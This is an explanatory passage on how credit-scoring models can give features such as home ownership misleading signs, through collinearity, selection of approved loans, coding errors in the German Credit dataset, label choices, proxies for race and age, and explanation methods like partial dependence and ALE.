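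When the features carry different information, dropping one can make the model's predictions much worse. For the 2,000 borrowers, a model with income and ownership has a Gini of 0.35. Removing ownership lowers it to 0.33, which some lenders might accept for a simpler model. Removing income restores the expected sign on ownership but lowers the Gini to 0.15. The model without income would predict a default rate of 16.9 percent for high-income renters, whose actual rate is 4.5 percent, and 9.8 percent for low-income owners, whose actual rate is 25 percent.

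O'Brien's *Dropping Highly Collinear Variables from a Model* argues that if removing a variable substantially changes the result of most interest, the variable typically belongs in the model. So if dropping income returns another feature's sign to the expected direction, that is a reason to keep income.

### Checking a reversed sign

An analyst can start by removing, one at a time, the features most correlated with the suspect feature and refitting the model each time. If the sign on ownership changes only when income is removed, income accounts for the reversal. In *When does multicollinearity bias coefficients and cause type 1 errors?*, Kalnins recommends always presenting results with and without the correlated variable.

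Kalnins also proposes a screening rule. A coefficient may be a false positive if its feature has a correlation of about 0.3 or more with another feature, the two features have coefficients of opposite sign, and the first feature's correlation with the outcome has the opposite sign to its coefficient. (If the two features are negatively correlated, the second condition is that their coefficients have the same sign.) Ownership among the 2,000 borrowers meets all three conditions, even though the data were constructed so that its reversal is real. The rule is therefore useful for finding coefficients to investigate, but not for deciding which to remove.

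Resampling shows whether the sign is stable. The analyst draws 2,000 borrowers at random from the original 2,000, with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. In the example, the ownership coefficient would be positive in roughly 96 percent of the samples, which is fairly stable but not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 20,000 borrowers in the same proportions, it would be positive almost every time. For near-duplicate features, the sign might hold in only 60 or 70 percent of samples. If software chose the features, the software should choose them again in each sample, because a different choice can also change the sign.

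Finally, the analyst can compare owners' and renters' default rates within bands of the correlated feature to see whether one group of borrowers is responsible for the reversal. The number of defaults in each cell matters as much as the rate. Only 9 high-income renters defaulted in the example, so the gap between 4.5 and 6 percent could easily be due to chance. The bands must also be narrow enough to compare similar people. If low-income renters earn much less than low-income owners, the comparison still mixes the effects of income and ownership.

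## How training data produce a false direction

Training data produce a false direction when the borrowers in the data differ from the people the lender will score, or when the records describe those borrowers inaccurately. The model can then fit its training data very well and still give a feature the wrong direction. By contrast, when adding income reverses the sign on home ownership, the new sign still correctly describes the borrowers in the data.

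### Loans the lender never made

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 home owners and 1,000 renters apply for loans, and half of each group has a good reference from an earlier creditor. The lender approves every owner but only the renters with good references.

| Default rate | Good reference | Bad reference | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
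| Owners | 4% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Renters | 5% | 25% | 15% | 5% |

Owners default less often than renters, both overall and among applicants with the same type of reference. But a logistic model trained on the approved loans, without the references, gives ownership a coefficient of +0.95, which multiplies the predicted odds of default by 2.6. If the model were trained on outcomes for all 2,000 applicants, the coefficient would be −0.26. If the lender relies on the model trained on approved loans and starts approving every renter, the model will predict a 5 percent default rate for them, but the actual rate will be 15 percent.

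The false sign arises because the lender held renters to a higher standard than owners and used information that the model lacks to do so. Adding the reference to the model changes the ownership coefficient to −0.23, because the model can then compare owners and renters who have good references. It still has no data on renters with bad references. It applies the same ownership coefficient to them as to everyone else, and so predicts a default rate of 24 percent, which happens to be close to the true 25 percent.

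Applicants also select themselves into the repayment data. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) point out in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that a lender sees repayment only if the applicant accepts its terms, and that this choice may depend on things the application does not record. For example, the safest owners might decline because they have a cheaper offer from another bank.

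### Reject inference and its limits

Reject inference methods estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the training data. In the simplest version, the lender scores the rejected applicants with its existing model. In the example, the model predicts a 5 percent default rate for the 500 rejected renters, so the lender adds them to the data with 25 marked as defaults. The renters' default rate stays at 5 percent, and the sign on ownership does not change.

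The lender could instead assume that rejected renters are worse than approved ones. If it doubles their default rate to 10 percent, the rate for all renters becomes 7.5 percent, and owners still look riskier. The sign reverses only if the assumed rate exceeds 19 percent, almost four times the rate among approved renters. The true rate is 25 percent, but the lender cannot learn this from its own records.

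Some researchers use rejected applicants' repayment of other debts as a substitute for the missing outcome. Others compare lenient and strict loan officers. If a bank assigns applications to officers at random, the extra loans that lenient officers approve show how borderline applicants repay. Neither method covers every rejected applicant, since some have no other debts and even lenient officers turn some people down.

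Rambachan and colleagues calculate a range rather than a single estimate. The analyst first states how much the default rates of funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded features could differ. If d is the unfunded group's rate minus the funded group's, then:

default rate of all applicants = default rate of funded applicants + share unfunded × d

For renters, this is 5 percent plus half of d. If d is between 0 and 25 percentage points, the renters' default rate is between 5 and 17.5 percent. The owners' rate is known to be 12 percent because the lender funded all of them. The data therefore don't show which group is riskier. Renters are riskier if d is above 14 points, so the analyst has to judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

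Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal-loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions about unfunded applicants considerably changed who counted as low or high risk. When they ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of unrecorded difference at which this gap disappears. The method makes the assumption explicit, but the analyst still has to choose it, and a cautious choice may give a range too wide to determine a feature's sign.

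### Wrong codes in the German Credit data

The best-known case of false directions in credit data comes from an error in the documentation of the German Credit dataset. The dataset describes 1,000 loans, 700 good and 300 bad, that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It is a standard test case for research on fairness and explanation. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey of 200 datasets in which it ranks third by use, with 35 papers.

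Most researchers know the dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, and the repository added a corrected version. The new entry, *South German Credit* (2019), warns that the old one "suffers from severe errors in the coding information".

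The data file stores most answers as code numbers, and the 1994 documentation gives the wrong descriptions for many of them. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* preserves the original German descriptions and lists how often each answer occurs among good and bad loans. Those frequencies give the share of bad loans for each code.

| Feature and code | 1994 description | Original description | Bad loans |
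|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history, 0 | No credits, or all repaid duly | Hesitant payment in the past | 63% |
| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or credits elsewhere | Earlier credits at this bank repaid without problems | 17% |
| Checking account, 1 | Overdrawn | No account | 49% |
| Checking account, 4 | No account | At least 200 marks, or a salary account for a year or more | 12% |
| Housing, 1 | Rented | Free of charge | 39% |
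| Housing, 2 | Owned | Rented | 26% |
| Housing, 3 | Free of charge | Owned | 41% |
| Property, 1 | Real estate | None or unknown | 21% |
| Property, 4 | None or unknown | House or land | 44% |

The wrong descriptions made bad payers look safe. Al-Aradi (2014), in *Credit Scoring via Logistic Regression*, fitted a model to the old version and found that a "critical" credit history multiplied the odds of being a good borrower by 5.3, compared with having repaid everything. Having no checking account multiplied them by 6.25, compared with being overdrawn. To explain the first result, Al-Aradi suggested that the bank might have examined applicants with poor histories more strictly, or that someone might have mislabelled the categories. The categories were mislabelled, and the "critical" borrowers were the bank's most reliable repeat customers.

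Al-Aradi's results also reflect another error. The old documentation shifts the descriptions of loan purposes by one place, so loans for new cars appear as loans for used cars. Al-Aradi noticed that only one borrower in the "retraining" category had bad credit. That code belongs to holidays, which had just one bad loan according to the Hamburg table, while retraining had 34.

For housing, the correction instead replaced an expected direction with a counter-intuitive one. In the old version, 26 percent of "owners" and 39 percent of "renters" had bad loans. Most people would expect this, so nobody had reason to question it. Actually, 41 percent of owners and 26 percent of renters had bad loans, which also runs against the pattern in the LendingClub loans.

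The share of income spent on instalments can be misread in a similar way. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists it as a number from 1 to 4, which suggests that 4 is the heaviest burden. In the original table, 4 means instalments below 20 percent of disposable income and 1 means 35 percent or more. Bad loans were more common in the lightest group (33 percent) than in the heaviest (25 percent), so the misreading again hides an odd direction by making bad loans appear to increase with the burden.

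Selection may explain why owners look so risky even with the right codes. The code numbers are also points based on experienced loan officers' judgment, and owners got the most points for housing and property. If officers approved otherwise weak applicants because they owned a home, approved owners would default more, as in the invented example. Owners may also have taken larger or longer loans. The data include only approved applicants, so they can't be used to measure how much selection contributed.

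The foreign-worker feature matters most for discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that its codes were reversed, so fewer than 5 percent of this German bank's borrowers appeared to be German. The reversed codes made foreign workers look almost three times as likely as other borrowers to have a bad loan (31 against 11 percent). With the correct codes, foreign workers have the 11 percent rate. But there were only 37 of them, four with bad loans, so their underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 25 percent.

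### What the correction changed

Correcting a description does not change a model's predictions. The training procedure uses only the codes, so it finds the same patterns whether code 2 means "owned" or "rented". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* therefore considers the foreign-worker error harmless for numerical results, though the error can produce counter-intuitive explanations. This also means that no accuracy test could have exposed it.

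Unlike the other features, sex is used by researchers to divide borrowers into groups and compare how a model treats them. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one feature, and code 2 covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. The old documentation describes all 310 people with this code as women, but going by the frequencies in the Hamburg table, about 204 of them were single men. It also assigns the code for the 92 single women to married or widowed men. Anyone who extracts sex from the old version therefore gets a group of "women" that is about two-thirds male. The correction cannot fix this, because the data file doesn't separate the men and women who share code 2.

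The dataset also contains far more bad loans than the bank's actual lending did. This oversampling raises every group's default rate but does not reverse any feature's direction, because it multiplies each group's odds of default by the same factor. In a logistic model, it mainly changes the constant term. If 5 percent of the bank's loans had gone bad, the rates for owners and renters would be about 8 and 4 percent instead of 41 and 26, and the odds ratio between them would still be about 1.95.

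Researchers kept using the faulty documentation after 2019. The 2021 survey of fairness datasets splits the combined feature into "sex" and "marital status", and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* names the survey among the works that the error affected. It is less clear whether two papers from 2026 used the faulty documentation. *Representation Fidelity* chose the dataset partly for its "clear encoding" and lists the age of the data and the oversampling as drawbacks, but not the wrong codes. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) explain how changes in checking account, credit history and housing would turn a rejected applicant into an acceptable one. They describe the data as 27 attributes of 1,000 applicants, which does not show which coding they used. The choice of coding could reverse the advice that an explanation like theirs gives an applicant.

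### What the label counts as default

A feature can also get a misleading sign because the label measures something other than what the lender wants to predict. Suppose 8 percent of homeowners and 10 percent of renters default on a personal loan. Another 4 percent of homeowners repay that loan but fall behind on a mortgage, and another 1 percent of renters fall behind only on some other debt. Homeowners are safer than renters if the label counts only the personal loan, but riskier if it counts any debt (12 against 11 percent). A model trained on the second label would be accurate for that label, but its sign for home ownership would be wrong for a lender predicting losses on its personal loans.

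How long a lender watches for defaults can have a similar effect. Owners with savings might keep paying for a year after losing a job and then default, so a 12-month label would miss them. *Appendix C — Datasets*, from an online textbook on credit scoring, treats the choice of dataset as part of the model because the model takes its definition of default and its observation window from the data.

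Sources describe the German Credit label differently. According to the corrected UCI entry, it records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes it more strictly, as whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a course page, describes it as the bank's opinion of the applicants. If that were true, the model would be predicting what loan officers thought of applicants, and the signs of its features could not be used to infer who repays.

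### When the lender has already acted

Some borrowers look safe because the lender has already acted to reduce their risk. Suppose a credit-card company lowers the limit of every customer who misses a payment, which leaves them less to borrow and repay. The cut reduces these customers' default rate from 15 percent to 6 percent, below the 8 percent rate among customers who have never missed a payment. A model trained on these records predicts lower risk for customers who have missed a payment.

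That prediction is accurate as long as the company keeps cutting limits. If it uses the model's score to decide whose limits to cut, it will not cut these customers' limits, and 15 percent will default. The data give Pr[default | missed payment] under the old policy, but the company needs Pr[default | missed payment, do(no cut)]. The distortion can also go the other way, because cutting a limit may take away money a household relied on in an emergency and make a fairly safe customer default.

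A well-known medical case has the same structure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predict which patients with pneumonia will die, so that hospitals can treat low-risk patients at home. In an earlier project, a rule-learning program had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but this was because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without that treatment.

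The researchers in that project chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network because the network might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones that nobody had spotted. Caruana and colleagues later used a model that shows each feature's effect as a separate curve, so that doctors could find the asthma effect and remove it. This works when an expert recognises the direction as absurd. Few people would find it absurd for owners to default either more or less than renters, so a lender needs other ways to check the sign on ownership.

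### Telling an artefact from a real pattern

The simplest check is to read the codebook, ideally the original in its original language. An analyst can also compare the number of people in each category with what they know about the population. If the codes imply that a German bank had almost no German customers, that points to an error. Another check is to look at features whose direction is hardly in doubt. If people with a clean payment record default more than people who paid late, the codes for other features may also be wrong. Copies of a codebook can introduce errors too. Penn State's English version of the code table swaps the headings for good and bad loans. As labelled, the table shows that most customers with at least 200 marks in their account defaulted, but in the sample used for a decision tree on the same page, 86 percent of customers with money in their account were creditworthy.

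The analyst next examines the approval rules by comparing approval rates for owners and renters and asking loan officers what they considered that the model does not include. In the example with references, the lender approved 100 percent of owners and 50 percent of renters, and that gap alone is reason to distrust the sign. If some branches approved nearly everyone, comparing owners and renters at those branches largely avoids the problem. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate how much worse rejected renters would have to be for the sign to change, as in the calculation that gave 14 points.

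Later cohorts can help test whether a sign is real if the lender's policy has changed. Suppose the lender starts to require good references from owners too. In the next cohort, approved owners default at 4 percent and approved renters at 5 percent, so the sign on ownership reverses although applicants behave as before. A sign that stays the same after such a change is more likely to be real. This check cannot detect a coding error, which persists as long as the lender uses the same codes. A real pattern may also change when house prices or interest rates do.

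The strongest evidence on selection comes from approving some applicants at random. The lender could lend to 100 of the 500 rejected renters, chosen by lottery. Each of the 100 represents five rejected renters, so if 25 of them default, the estimate for all 500 is 125 defaults. Adding the 25 defaults among the renters the lender approved anyway gives 150 defaults among 1,000 renters, or 15 percent. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so this result would rule out the model's 5 percent but would not establish that renters are riskier than owners, who default at 12 percent. A larger lottery would settle the question but would also produce more bad loans.

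Random approvals can also keep a model accurate over time. *Credit Scoring Theory, Methods, and Practice*, an online textbook, compares a model that a lender retrains only on accepted loans with one that also learns from a 5 percent random sample. The random sample prevents accuracy from declining from one cohort to the next, though the difference is only about 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. A lender can do the same for interventions by leaving the credit limits of a few randomly chosen customers unchanged after a missed payment. Their default rate shows the risk that follows a missed payment when the lender does not intervene.

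## How a neutral feature comes to stand for a protected group

A model's weights can reflect racial differences even when race is left out of the model. If a group defaults more often than the model's features predict, training assigns part of the difference to features that are more common in that group. Leaving out income reversed the sign on home ownership in much the same way among the 2,000 invented borrowers. A lender can correct that by adding income to its model, but it usually cannot add race.

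### The weight that a missing group adds

Suppose default depends on home ownership, X, and on membership in a group, G. X is 1 for owners and 0 for renters, and G is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

chance of default = α + βX + γG

Here α is the default rate of renters outside the group, β is the difference between owners and renters of the same group, and γ is the difference between members and non-members with the same housing. If the group makes up a share p1 of owners and p0 of renters, the average default rate is α + β + γp1 for owners and α + γp0 for renters. A linear model that omits G gives ownership the difference between these two averages:

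coefficient on X = β + γ(p1 − p0) = β + γδ

The term γδ is the proxy weight, the part of the coefficient that comes from the link between ownership and the group. It is zero if group members and non-members with the same housing status default equally often (γ = 0), or if the group makes up the same share of owners as of renters (δ = 0).

For example, suppose the group makes up 20 percent of owners and 50 percent of renters, and its default rate is 10 percentage points higher for reasons the model's inputs don't capture. Then δ is −0.30 and the proxy weight is −3 percentage points.

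| Default rate | Non-members | Members | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Owners, if ownership has no effect of its own | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Owners, if they are 1 point riskier in each group | 11% | 21% | 13% |

If ownership has no effect of its own, the model still scores owners as 3 points safer than renters. If owners are 1 point riskier than renters within each group, the model scores them as 2 points safer.

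The formula also works when the model has other features. γ then compares members and non-members whose other features match, and δ compares the group's share among otherwise similar owners and renters. Adding a feature that explains part of the gap between the groups, such as income, therefore tends to shrink the proxy weight on ownership. In logistic regression the formula is only approximate, but the pattern is similar. If there were equal numbers of owners and renters, and owners were riskier in each group, adding G to the model would change the coefficient on ownership from −0.17 to about +0.09.

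γ is a statistical difference with social causes, and should not be read as an effect of race or sex on how people behave. It reflects whatever differs between the groups, affects default and is missing from the model. Members may have less family wealth to fall back on, for example, or face discrimination from employers. They may also have been offered worse loans. Rice and Swesnik (2013), in *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color*, cite a comparison of similar low- and moderate-income borrowers, in which the default rate was four to five times higher on subprime mortgages than on low-cost fixed-rate ones. They write that lenders steered people of color to subprime loans even when they qualified for cheaper credit. A model that omits loan terms attributes the resulting defaults to the borrowers.

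### Proxies behind an expected sign

In the example, the proxy weight makes owners look safer, as most people expect, so a check for unexpected signs would not flag it. The proxy effect would make ownership look risky only if the group with more owners also defaulted more than its other features predicted.

In the United States, by contrast, a link between homeownership and race would tend to make owners look safer, because Black households are less likely than white ones to own their homes, and the Federal Reserve found in 2007 that Black borrowers defaulted more than other borrowers with similar credit scores. If a US model scores owners as riskier, that is therefore only weak evidence that it uses homeownership as a proxy for race. Scoring owners as safer, as expected, is no evidence that the model is free of such a proxy.

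Proxy weight can also cancel a real effect. If owners in the example were 3 points riskier than renters within each group, the coefficient on ownership would be exactly zero. Feature-selection software would probably drop ownership, so the model would have no ownership coefficient whose sign someone could check.

### Measuring the proxy weight

An analyst who knows each borrower's group can add G to the model and see how much the coefficient on ownership changes. The coefficient goes from β + γδ to β, and the difference, γδ, is the proxy weight. In the example, the coefficient would move from −3 points to 0, or from −2 points to +1. This test uses data on every borrower, but its simplest version assumes that group membership changes everyone's risk by the same amount.

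The analyst can instead train the model on one group only. Among non-members, G is always 0, so it cannot affect the weight on ownership, and the analyst compares 10 percent with 10 percent, or 11 with 10. This avoids assuming a uniform shift, but the sample is smaller and the weights describe only that group. If ownership matters more for non-members than for members, its weight can change even without a proxy effect.

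Neither test explains why members default more or shows whether ownership itself affects default.

The shift also needs its own margin of error. Analysts often treat the models with and without G as independent, although both use the same data. The two coefficients tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample, so assuming independence overstates the uncertainty about the difference between them. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) derives a correction for audits of pricing algorithms and applies it to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers. With the correction, the shift was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the study's threshold for size. The data describe zip codes rather than individual customers, so the results illustrate the method but do not establish whether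 any insurer discriminates.

### The Federal Reserve's test of credit scores

In 2003, Congress ordered two agencies to study whether credit-based scores act as proxies for protected groups. The Federal Reserve, which studied lending, matched 301,536 records from the credit bureau TransUnion with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. The credit records were drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004.

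The staff built their own scoring model, following industry practice as far as they could. It used 19 features chosen from 312 in the credit files, and ranked people from 0 to 100. To test for racial proxies, the staff kept the same features and estimated their weights again, once with white borrowers only and once with all borrowers plus indicators for race. They left the indicators out when they calculated scores.

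Black borrowers scored an average of 28.3 points below white borrowers. Both race-neutral models raised Black borrowers' average score by only 0.1 point, and predictions were about as accurate as before. A proxy effect that inflated every weight in proportion would not change the ranks, but the Federal Reserve also compared the weights and found only minor differences. It reported little evidence of a proxy effect by sex but did not publish the detailed results.

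According to the Federal Reserve, the effect by race was small mainly because no feature in the model had a correlation with race above 0.1. In the formula, δ was small even though γ was not zero. This result may not apply to home ownership, which credit files record only indirectly, through mortgages. The 30-point gap in ownership between Black and white households implies a correlation of roughly 0.2, so ownership could be a stronger proxy for race than the features in the model.

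The race test shows that nearly all of the 28.3-point gap came from features that also predict default among white borrowers, but this does not rule out disparate impact from the scores.

The results for age were different. When the staff estimated the weights with indicators for age, the average score of people aged 62 or older rose by 1.5 points and that of people under 30 fell by 0.4. Most of the change came from one feature, the average age of the accounts in a person's credit file. Older accounts lowered predicted risk, as one would expect, but the original model understated the effect.

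This is surprising, because older people tend to have older accounts and to default less, so a proxy for age should have exaggerated the benefit of old accounts. A follow-up paper by Avery, Brevoort and Canner, *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2010), explains that the feature predicts default better among people of the same age than among people of different ages. An average account age of ten years is long for a 30-year-old but short for a 60-year-old. The formula gives the observed result if older people default slightly more than younger people with equally old accounts and otherwise similar records. The sign of γ can therefore differ from the sign of the overall gap between groups.

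Dropping the feature would have made the distortion worse. On the scorecard for people with clean credit records, dropping it would have raised the average score of those under 30 by 5.4 points, and the original model already scored young people slightly too high. Using the age-neutral weights for this feature would have removed almost all of the distortion for younger people, but only about half of it for those aged 62 or older.

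Correcting for age also made scores less accurate for recent immigrants. Like young people, they have short US credit histories, but they default less often than their scores predict. The age-neutral models lowered their average score by another 0.7 points.

### Unequal access to credit

Rice and Swesnik, who worked at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights organisation, object to the credit records themselves. Borrowers in communities with few banks often rely on finance companies and payday lenders. Scoring models may count finance-company loans against these borrowers, and payday loans typically appear in credit files only if they go unpaid. Rice and Swesnik compare this to giving someone a driving test in a car with faulty brakes and blaming the driver for the result.

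The Federal Reserve had examined finance-company accounts because of similar public concerns. The weight on the number of recent personal loans from finance companies hardly changed in the race-neutral models, and dropping this feature from one scorecard made predictions less accurate for every racial group. This is good evidence that the feature did not stand in for race, but it does not answer Rice and Swesnik's objection, which is about the causes of β, while the proxy test measures γδ. If expensive loans cause people of every race to default more, the feature will pass the test and still penalise the communities with the least access to cheaper credit.

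The results also apply only to the Federal Reserve's model. The Federal Reserve argued that they should carry over to other scores based on similar credit records, but lenders that use other kinds of data would need to run the test themselves.

### The FTC's test of insurance scores

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, studied car insurance in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). These scores use credit history to predict claims rather than default. The FTC's main data covered policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 at five insurers that together had 27 percent of the market.

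The scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so they were not solely a proxy for race or ethnicity. To measure any partial proxy effect, the staff added controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The table shows the results for three types of cover. Its first column of figures compares claims by African American and white customers, adjusted for risk factors other than the scores.

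| Type of cover | Extra cost of African American customers' claims | Claims cost of the lowest-scoring tenth relative to the highest, without controls | The same, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 48% | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 43% | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 63% | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The FTC found no proxy effect for a fourth type, property damage. This fits the formula, because African American and Hispanic customers' claims did not cost significantly more than white customers' claims. The FTC advised caution about the result for comprehensive cover, which includes theft, because its data had no good measure of local theft risk. Some of the 63 percent may therefore reflect where people lived.

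Across all four types, using the scores raised predicted claims by 10 percent for African Americans and 4.2 percent for Hispanics. The increases were 8.9 and 3.5 percent with the score weights from the models that included the controls. A proxy effect therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics.

Three of the four other features the FTC tested also had proxy effects. For instance, the number of years a customer had been with the insurer raised predicted claims for African Americans by 0.4 percent without the controls and 0.1 percent with them. Most of this tiny effect was therefore a proxy effect.

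The FTC issued the report by a vote of 4 to 1. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) objected that the agency had relied on data the industry volunteered, when the agency could have compelled insurers to provide better data. She also criticised the imprecise information on race, some of which came from surnames and the make-up of census blocks, and said the true proxy effect might be greater. Insurance Journal's *Consumer, Civil Rights Groups* (2007) reported that several advocacy groups considered the study fatally flawed because insurers controlled the data, but also took its results as confirmation that the scores were a proxy for race.

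Three of the commissioners who approved the report replied in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (2007). They said that the insurers had given written assurances that the data were reliable. The insurers also had no information on customers' race, so they could not have manipulated the data on that basis. The commissioners acknowledged that the race data were imprecise but knew of nothing more precise. They added that a Texas study with data obtained directly from insurers had reached similar conclusions. However, the Texas findings they cited concern how scores relate to claims and race, and include no estimate of the proxy effect.

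The reply is stronger on manipulation than on measurement error. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that estimating race instead of observing it usually shrinks the measured differences between groups, even when most of the estimates are right. If γ is too small, some of the proxy weight stays on the insurance score. The FTC's figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. But the proxy effect would have to be more than four times the estimate to account for most of the increase for African Americans.

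### An audit of a fintech lender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, December 2025) audits a large US online lending platform. It uses data on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, including all the features the platform used to estimate risk. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from first names.

The main test compares a lender's returns on loans to different groups, which should be similar if its interest rates accurately reflect risk. Default rates alone cannot show whether pricing is accurate, because a riskier group will default more even when it pays the right rate.

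| Borrowers | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 10.6–12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 8.3% |

These returns suggest that the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, compared with other borrowers. Deliberate pricing does not explain the gaps in returns, because the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. Differences in how people shop for loans do not seem to explain the gaps either, because the pattern was similar in a simulation where every approved applicant accepted the loan they first requested.

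The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same features, without race or gender. The substitute clearly underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. Its estimates were accurate for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform's actual pricing showed the same pattern, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

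Coots and colleagues plot these errors across levels of predicted risk and estimate the effects of correcting them by adding race and gender to the model. Approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter would rise only from 66.5 to 66.7 percent, so a lender that checked only this measure of accuracy would miss the errors.

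Leaving group membership out of a model can cause it both to underestimate the group's risk and to use proxies that count against the group. Suppose the invented example has equal numbers of owners and renters, and ownership has no effect of its own on default. The model predicts a 12 percent default rate for owners and 15 percent for renters. Members' average prediction is about 14 percent, well below their actual rate of 20 percent. Renters outside the group get a prediction of 15 percent, although only 10 percent of them default. The proxy shifts part of the group's extra risk onto non-members who also rent.

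The audit suggests that γ was not zero for Black borrowers even after the model had used all of the platform's features, so any of those features that remained correlated with race could carry some proxy weight. The audit did not measure the proxy weight of individual features.

Coots and colleagues do not identify the cause of the errors, but they raise the possibility that groups differ in access to informal financial support, such as help from family during a crisis. They conclude that adding race and gender would correct the errors but violate fair-lending law, so ignoring race and gender conflicts with charging equally risky borrowers the same price. They also say miscalibration does not necessarily mean the developers were negligent.

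The evidence comes from one platform and covers the pricing of loans it made, so it does not show whether the platform wrongly rejected anyone. The repayment period also overlapped with the pandemic, which may have affected some groups more than others. The finding for Black borrowers is more credible because the Federal Reserve found an error in the same direction in data from 2003 and 2004.

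## What explanation methods report about a feature's direction

Standard explanation methods can assign opposite directions to home ownership in the same model. This happens mainly because the methods treat correlated features differently, and home ownership is correlated with higher income.

The 2,000 invented borrowers make this easy to see, because a model of them needs only four predictions. Suppose a boosted-tree model reproduces each group's default rate exactly:

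| Predicted chance of default | Owners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 6% (800 borrowers) | 4.5% (200 borrowers) |
| Low income | 25% (200 borrowers) | 20% (800 borrowers) |

The average prediction is 13.35 percent. The model predicts higher risk for an owner than for a renter at either income. A model with dozens of features has too many combinations to list this way, so analysts rely on summaries.

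### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

To calculate partial dependence, the analyst sets every borrower's housing to "own", averages the predictions, and then does the same with "rent". Half of the borrowers have high incomes, so the averages are (6 + 25) / 2 = 15.5 percent for owning and (4.5 + 20) / 2 = 12.25 percent for renting. By this measure, ownership raises predicted risk by 3.25 percentage points.

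The analyst could instead average the predictions separately for people who actually own and people who rent. Those averages are 9.8 and 16.9 percent, so ownership appears to lower risk by 7.1 points. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) calls a chart of such averages a marginal plot, though some software also uses that name for partial dependence. The chart's bias resembles that of a regression that omits a relevant variable, here income.

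Partial dependence can also go wrong because it relies on predictions for combinations of features that rarely occur. Setting everyone's housing to "rent" creates renters who still owe $200,000 on a mortgage. The training data contains no such people, and a tree may give them an almost arbitrary prediction. Apley showed this with 200 simulated cases in which two features were nearly equal. A tree model's partial dependence curves were far from the true effects because they averaged in predictions for cases where the two features differed widely.

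Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which Apley introduced, avoid most of this extrapolation. To plot the effect of income, the analyst divides its range into narrow intervals, such as $40,000 to $42,000. For the borrowers in each interval, the analyst changes income from the lower end to the upper end and averages the changes in the prediction. Each borrower's other features stay the same, so they cancel out of the comparison. The running total of these averages gives the curve. The ALE curves were close to the true effects in the simulation and when Apley fitted neural networks to 50 new samples.

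ALE helps less with home ownership, which has no narrow intervals. The only possible change is from "rent" to "own". It raises the prediction by 1.5 points at high income and 5 points at low income, so the average depends on whom the analyst includes:

- all borrowers: +3.25 points, the same as partial dependence
- owners only: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5 = +2.2 points
- renters only: 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = +4.3 points

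The direction is the same in all three cases, and it agrees with partial dependence.

### Averages that hide opposite directions

An average can be flat even though the feature changes every borrower's prediction. Suppose the model predicted 18.5 percent for low-income owners instead of 25 percent. Ownership would then add 1.5 points for high-income borrowers and subtract 1.5 points for low-income ones, and partial dependence would be 12.25 percent for both owning and renting. ALE would not solve the problem, because it would give +0.9 points if the analyst averaged over owners and −0.9 over renters.

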